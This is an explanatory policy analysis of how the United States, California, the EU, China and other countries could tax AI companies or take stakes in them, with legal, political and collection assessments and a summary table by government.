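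*What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, argues that a government can collect a tax in shares, and relies on a 1929 Supreme Court case. Maryland required companies that packed oysters to give the state a tenth of the empty shells, which it put back in Chesapeake Bay so that young oysters could grow on them. The Court allowed this because the state could have demanded the same percentage in money. The paper argues that shares are ordinary articles of commerce, as the shells were.

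That case is now weaker support than it looks because of a 2015 ruling. The Court considered a federal programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up. Eight justices held that this was a taking, for which the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation". The government had cited the oyster case, but Chief Justice John Roberts answered that wild oysters belonged to Maryland until it let people harvest them, whereas raisins belong to the growers. OpenAI's shares are much more like the raisins because they are private property.

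Supporters of the levy can reply that the raisin programme was a market regulation, not a tax, and that courts don't normally treat taxes as takings. But a judge might decide that a demand for half of a company is a taking even if the law calls it a tax. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* calls the word "tax" a euphemism for confiscation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a takings lawsuit, and concede that the government would have to pay fair market value if it lost. The public would then gain only if the shares later rose in value.

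A smaller levy that companies could pay in cash or shares would be much easier to defend. Congress charged companies a small yearly tax based on the value of their capital stock from 1916 to 1926 and again from 1933 to 1945, and courts accepted it as a tax on doing business. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman have proposed a modern version at 0.2% a year, payable in shares if the company prefers. At OpenAI's July valuation of $852 billion, this would raise $1.7 billion a year, far less than Sanders wants but more than 3% of the company's expected 2026 revenue.

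### Money Washington has taken without a tax law

The Trump administration has also obtained money and equity by bargaining with companies. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China, in return for export licences. When Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's stronger H200 chip that December, he raised the rate to 25%.

This arrangement was legally shaky. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. In January 2026 the administration found a neater method. The chips are made in Taiwan and have to go through the United States for testing on the way to China, so officials charge a 25% tariff when they arrive for testing. Neither company sued, since both preferred giving up a quarter of the revenue to losing the sales.

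The Commerce Department could try the same bargain with AI models, offering a developer a licence to serve foreigners in return for part of its foreign revenue. A little over a third of Anthropic's 2025 sales were abroad. If that share held in the half-year when its revenue was $16.3 billion, a 15% cut would have come to more than $800 million. No developer is known to have received such a demand. A developer could challenge it as an unlawful fee, but one that needed the licence quickly might pay anyway.

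The government obtained its stake in Intel differently, by taking nearly 10% of the company's shares in August 2025 in exchange for $8.9 billion in federal grants that Intel had won but not yet received. The government has no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. Even after the sell-off in Intel's shares, the stake was worth more than four times what the government had paid. Frontier developers don't have large unpaid grants that Trump could convert into shares, but they want other things from him, including export licences, electricity permits and protection from state laws.

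OpenAI's offer of 5% would probably take this form. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* reported in June that the White House was considering something similar to Sanders' plan on a smaller scale. Bearer-Friend and Polcz object that a voluntary deal would probably involve non-voting shares, and that this president or the next could cancel it without anyone's approval. They think companies would in effect be bribing Trump to delay regulation. The British magazine Prospect (2026) similarly suggests that Sam Altman may see 5% as a low price for that kind of protection.

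A president can collect shares this way but can't hand out the proceeds, because federal money goes to the Treasury and only Congress can authorize spending it. Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but "no formal fund exists, and one cannot be created by executive order," Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told Leddy.

### The votes in Congress

Congress can pass taxes more easily than safety laws, because a procedure called budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. If Democrats win both chambers in the 2026 midterms, they could use it to get a tax on AI revenue or data centres through Congress from January 2027 without Republican votes.

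Trump could veto a large AI tax, and the Democrats could not override him alone. He likes the idea of the public owning shares in AI companies but has shown no interest in taxing AI revenue. A large AI tax is therefore unlikely before January 2029, unless he accepts one as part of a wider budget deal. Budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, excludes measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. The Senate could probably use it to create a levy paid in shares, but not to give the government's directors a duty to protect public safety. The parts of Sanders's bill meant to slow the companies down would therefore need 60 votes.

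### California's failed wealth tax

The apportionment rule binds only Congress, so a state can tax wealth directly if its own constitution allows it. In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents with more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for health care. It would have taxed many people who have become rich from AI, though it did not target AI. About 52% voted no, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*.

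Opponents of the tax outspent supporters ten to one. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million to the campaign against it, even though he had moved to Nevada before the date that decided who would owe the tax, according to Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won* (2026). The outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, also opposed it, arguing that it would drive rich taxpayers away. In June the union behind the tax had offered to cut the rate to 2%, but his office still considered the tax fundamentally flawed.

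A Stanford study reported by CBS News found that departing billionaires had already taken about $540 billion, or 30% of the taxable wealth, out of the state. The study estimated that the tax would likely raise about $30 billion, compared with the $100 billion that supporters expected. Departures alone don't explain that gap, because a 5% tax on the remaining $1.26 trillion would still raise $63 billion. The rest would have to come from other losses, such as avoidance or the income tax that those who left no longer pay. Supporters could answer that the state attracted more venture capital after they proposed the tax than before, which suggests that the companies stayed even where some of their owners left.

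Founders with shares in private companies may struggle to pay a tax in cash. Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, and OpenAI's owners hold much of their wealth in shares they can't easily sell. A state could accept shares as payment instead, but it would then have to manage them.

Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Legislators can't override it, so a new wealth tax would need another statewide vote. Supporters of Proposition 40 have talked about trying again in 2028. Voters were more willing to tax high incomes. Washington State kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted an 8.4% rate above the same threshold.

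The ban doesn't cover taxes on companies' use of AI, so California could still adopt something like the token tax that Tom Steyer proposed when he ran for governor. Steyer lost, and according to Bloomberg Government he never published a rate. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, opposed the billionaire tax (Dolan and Iyer, *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*) and has not taken up Steyer's idea. A state token tax would also invite a lawsuit under the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that forbids states from taxing online commerce more heavily than its offline equivalent.

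### What Europe can tax

European governments can tax what a foreign company sells to their residents, and they already do so through VAT. If a French customer buys a chatbot subscription for €20 a month before tax, the developer has to add 20%, or €4, and send it to the French treasury. Business customers can usually reclaim the VAT, so it falls mainly on consumers.

Tax treaties make profits harder to tax. Even where a developer has a fixed place of business in Europe, governments there can tax only the profits attributable to that place of business. This is one reason governments that want more tax from American technology companies have chosen taxes on revenue, which they argue the treaties don't cover.

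European governments can tax almost none of the share value. Congress could order Anthropic to issue new shares because American courts could enforce the order. France could pass the same law, but Anthropic's shares exist only under Delaware law, and no Delaware court would make the company issue new ones to comply. Treaties also generally give the right to tax gains on shares to the country where the seller lives, so Germany can tax a German resident who sells Anthropic shares at a profit but not a founder who lives in San Francisco.

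Mistral is the exception, because France can tax the company and any founders who live there. The French state investment bank, Bpifrance, already owns shares in Mistral. European governments can also buy shares in American developers on the stock market, as Norway's fund does with other technology companies, but they would have to pay the market price.

### Ways round the EU's unanimity rule

An EU-wide tax law needs all 27 governments to agree. In March 2018 the Commission proposed a 3% digital services tax, which is a tax on big online companies' local revenue, regardless of profit. Several governments blocked it, and a version limited to advertising failed a year later, according to Townhall's *Brussels' Spending Ambitions Are No Excuse to Tax American Innovation* (2026), an article opposing such taxes.

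The simplest way round the rule is for countries to act alone, and several have. France has charged a 3% digital services tax since 2019 on companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and more than €25 million in France, and its legislators have proposed doubling the rate (Jacobs, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs on any country imposing digital services taxes*). Italy, Spain and Austria have similar taxes.

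At least nine countries can also use a procedure called enhanced cooperation to adopt a law that binds only them. The other governments must authorise it by a qualified majority, and the European Parliament must consent. The procedure has a poor record on tax. Eleven countries got permission for a financial transaction tax in 2013 but never agreed on what to tax. A digital tax would probably be easier to design, since several countries already have one that works, but American retaliation would fall on a smaller group.

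The EU's search for new budget revenue may be more promising, because governments that dislike a tax can get something in return. On 21 November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed a 3% digital tax to help pay for the 2028–2034 budget. It would replace an unpopular general levy on companies, according to Euronews' *EU budget* (2026). The tax would cover online advertising, digital marketplaces and the sale of user data. It would apply to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and at least €50 million in digital revenue in the EU.

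The proposed EU tax would raise €5.9 billion a year, or about €13 per person in the EU, according to Commission estimates reported by *Politico* and cited by InfoCom. That figure leaves out AI companies. As proposed, the tax would cover Google's advertising but not an ordinary subscription to ChatGPT or Claude. Officials are still considering whether to include AI companies, but doing so would add little to the total for now. If 15% of OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue came from the EU, a 3% tax on that share would raise about $160 million.

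France, Italy, Spain and Denmark support a digital tax, while Sweden, Malta and Ireland don't, and the Netherlands has doubts. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* describes Germany as open to the idea. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said after a summit in November that the tax had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*.

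Ireland has the most to lose from an EU digital tax, because many American technology companies have their European head offices there. Its main business lobby, Ibec, wrote to the prime minister on 2 December to warn of a "severe risk" of American retaliation, according to *‘Severe risk’ proposed EU digital tax provokes Trump, business lobby warns Martin* (The Irish Times, 2026). *EU digital levy would be bad for Ireland* (2026), an analysis in The Irish Times, suggests that Ireland would rather work with allies to stop the proposal early than veto it alone.

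Starting on 17 December, EU leaders will try again to agree on the budget. If they accept the tax, governments will negotiate the details in 2027, and every member state will have to ratify the decision that lets the EU collect it. The tax still looks more likely to fail than to pass. But the EU is under pressure to find new money, since repayments of pandemic debt could take nearly a fifth of its annual budget, according to Danuše Nerudová, a member of the European Parliament quoted by InfoCom. If the tax passes, households won't receive a share directly, because the revenue will go into the EU budget, which pays for farm support and regional projects.

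### The global minimum tax

In 2021 about 140 countries agreed that large companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If a company pays less in one country, that country can collect the difference. If that country doesn't, the company's home country can, and if the home country also declines, other countries where the company operates can. The EU's law adopting these rules took effect in 2024.

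The backup rule would have given Europe a claim on profits made in the United States. If an American group had earned $100 billion at home and paid 5% tax, other countries could together have collected the 10 points needed to reach the 15% minimum, or $10 billion. The actual sum would usually have been smaller, because the rules count much of a company's postponed tax as paid.

In January 2026 the participating countries exempted groups with an American parent from both the home-country rule and the backup rule. Republicans in Congress had drafted a tax in 2025 on investors from countries that applied the backup rule to American companies, but dropped it when the other large economies promised an exemption. Countries can still top up the tax on profits made on their own territory. If an American developer reports $1 billion of profit in Ireland and pays the usual 12.5%, Ireland can collect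 another $25 million to bring the rate to the 15% minimum. It can't tax the profits that the developer reports in California.

Most European countries can therefore tax AI companies mainly through their sales, which are exactly what Washington least wants them to tax.

### American retaliation against digital taxes

On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax, regardless of any trade agreement with the United States. CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* (2026) described the threat as aimed at countries that tax American digital companies. The complaint that these taxes single out American companies has some basis, because the revenue thresholds mostly catch American companies. American trade officials concluded in 2021 that the Austrian, Spanish and British taxes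 discriminated against them.

The threat would be hard to carry out quickly, because Trump now has to rely mostly on Section 301 investigations. Trade officials opened the recent investigation into excess factory capacity on 11 March and proposed tariffs on 25 November, according to The National Law Review. A new case over digital taxes could be quicker, because officials could reuse their work from 2021, but it would still take time.

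American threats have led some countries to drop their digital taxes. Canada withdrew its tax in 2025 under American pressure, according to Antena 3's *Donald Trump anunță tarife de 100% pentru țările europene*, and India scrapped its own the same year while seeking a trade deal. France kept its tax, and President Emmanuel Macron said before a G7 meeting in June that he would not give in.

Costa's digital tax is financially unattractive for the EU. A five-point increase in US tariffs on everything the EU sells there could cost importers up to €26 billion a year, more than four times what the tax would raise. European customers would also pay part of the tax. After Britain introduced its 2% version in 2020, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers and Google added a 2% surcharge to advertisements shown in Britain, according to the Townhall article. The best argument for the tax is that sovereign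 governments should decide what to tax, and that giving way to tariff threats would encourage more of them.

### China taxes AI companies lightly

China's leaders could impose almost any of these taxes. The National People's Congress can pass a new tax law without facing a constitutional challenge or an opposition party. The government could also collect tax on most of the money, because people in China can normally exchange only $50,000 worth of yuan a year for foreign currency, and companies need official clearance to invest abroad. Officials can also stop founders from leaving the country, as they did with Manus's founders.

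These controls have gaps because much of the wealth is already offshore. Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax have parent companies in the Cayman Islands and list their shares in Hong Kong, and some also trade in New York. A founder who sells those shares may receive foreign currency outside China. Tax offices have recently pressed residents to declare foreign gains and pay the 20% they owe. But someone who settles in Singapore and has no family or business left in China would be difficult to tax.

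China currently gives AI companies tax breaks. Approved high-tech companies pay corporate tax at 15% instead of the normal 25%. They can also deduct research spending twice. Suppose a developer has sales of 10 billion yuan, research costs of 3 billion and other costs of 5 billion. Its profit is 2 billion, on which it would owe 300 million at the 15% rate. Deducting the research costs again gives it a tax loss of 1 billion, so it owes nothing.

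China also lacks some taxes that other countries use to tax large fortunes. It has no inheritance tax, and most people pay no tax on gains from shares listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen, though founders pay 20% on gains from selling restricted shares they held before a listing.

### State shareholdings and donations

The Chinese state's main claim on AI wealth comes from owning shares. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). City governments, including those of Hangzhou and Chengdu, invested in Zhipu before it went public. If these companies succeed, public bodies will own part of the gains. Sanders wants roughly the same for Americans, but China's stakes are much smaller and were bought with public money.

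Chinese officials have mostly used such gains to fund more industry, but from 2017 the government also moved 10% of its shares in many state-owned companies to the funds that back pensions. By the end of 2020, the shares transferred from centrally owned companies were worth about 1.7 trillion yuan. The government could transfer some of its AI shares in the same way, which would benefit pensioners without a new tax.

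Donations have been China's quickest way to get money from private technology companies. After the "common prosperity" campaign began in 2021, Tencent committed 100 billion yuan to social projects in two instalments, and Alibaba pledged the same amount. The two commitments totalled about $31 billion, or $22 for each person in China. No law set the amounts, but both companies knew what the leadership wanted.

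Alibaba and Tencent kept a lot of control over the money they pledged. Some of Alibaba's went to helping small businesses and farmers go digital, which could also bring it customers, and some of Tencent's went to basic science. Pledges like these depend on fear of the government, so officials can't count on them every year. A new campaign could raise similar sums from AI companies, but many of them are still losing money and have much less to give than Alibaba had in 2021.

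### Whether Beijing wants to share AI wealth with households

The evidence suggests that passing AI wealth to households isn't a priority for China's leadership. The central government is not known to have proposed any tax or levy in 2026 that would do so. Xi wrote in 2021 that China must avoid "welfarism", by which he meant benefits that encourage laziness. The leadership's plans for AI focus on productivity and catching up with the United States.

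In January 2026 China's labour ministry said it would prepare policies on AI's effects on employment. A year earlier Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of the AI company iFlytek, had proposed special unemployment insurance for people displaced by AI. Such insurance would help some of the people harmed by AI, but AI companies would not necessarily pay for it.

China's government can pay households when it wants to. Since 2025 it has given families 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three to encourage births. It may eventually prefer taxing a profitable AI industry to subsidising it. Mass unemployment among graduates would worry the leadership more than inequality does, and local governments need money, as their income from selling land has fallen by more than half since 2021.

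### Countries without a large developer

Most countries have neither frontier AI companies nor a market as big as Europe's. Their most practical tool is VAT, but it would raise little. In a country of 10 million people where 1 million pay $20 a month for a chatbot, a 15% VAT would raise $36 million a year, or $3.60 per person. If AI replaced many of the country's workers, the lost income tax could be far larger.

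Governments can tax data centres on their territory, but the owners can build elsewhere. Public pension funds can buy shares in developers at the market price, which gives citizens a claim on the profits. Poor countries could not buy much, because at a valuation of $1 trillion, 1% of a developer would cost $10 billion, more than 5% of Kenya's annual GDP.

Countries that acted together would be harder to retaliate against. Governments are negotiating a United Nations tax convention, including rules on taxing services sold across borders, and hope to finish it in 2027. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, so the convention could give other countries a common position but probably wouldn't bind the country where most of the companies are.

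### Verdicts by government

In the table, "collectable" means that officials could get most of the money owed, and "likely" covers the period until Trump's term ends in January 2029.

| Government | Instrument | Lawful | Collectable | Likely | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Tax on tokens or AI revenue | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Congress can tax an activity at a uniform rate, but Trump would probably veto it. |
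| United States | Higher taxes on profits and capital gains | Yes | Partly | Unlikely | Companies can postpone profits, founders can avoid selling, and Trump can veto an increase. |
| United States | 50% levy paid in shares | Doubtful | Yes | Very unlikely | A court may call it a taking, and few in Congress support it. |
| United States | Small stakes by agreement | Probably | Yes | Possible | OpenAI has offered shares and Trump likes the idea, but OpenAI's rivals have not agreed. |
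| California | Tax on billionaires' assets | Not since Proposition 42 | Partly | Very unlikely | Only another statewide vote could allow it, and rich residents can move. |
| California | Token tax | Uncertain | Yes | Unlikely | Federal law limits state taxes on online commerce, and Steyer lost. |
| European Union | EU-wide digital tax | Yes, if all 27 agree | Yes | Less than even | The budget needs money, but several governments object and any one can block it. |
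| EU countries | National digital taxes | Yes | Yes | Already in force | France and others collect them despite American threats. |
| EU countries | Levy on American developers' shares | No | No | No | No American court would enforce it. |
| China | Special tax on AI companies | Yes | Mostly | Unlikely | Beijing wants its developers to catch up with American ones. |
| China | State shareholdings | Yes | Yes | Already happening | State funds buy shares, though households see little of the gains. |
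| China | Large company donations | Yes | Yes | Possible | Another political campaign could prompt them, as in 2021. |
| Other countries | VAT on AI subscriptions | Yes | Mostly | Already common | Large developers can register and pay, and the United States objects less to VAT than to digital taxes. |
| Other countries | Digital services tax | Usually | Yes | In a few | Countries that depend on American trade tend to back down, as Canada did. |
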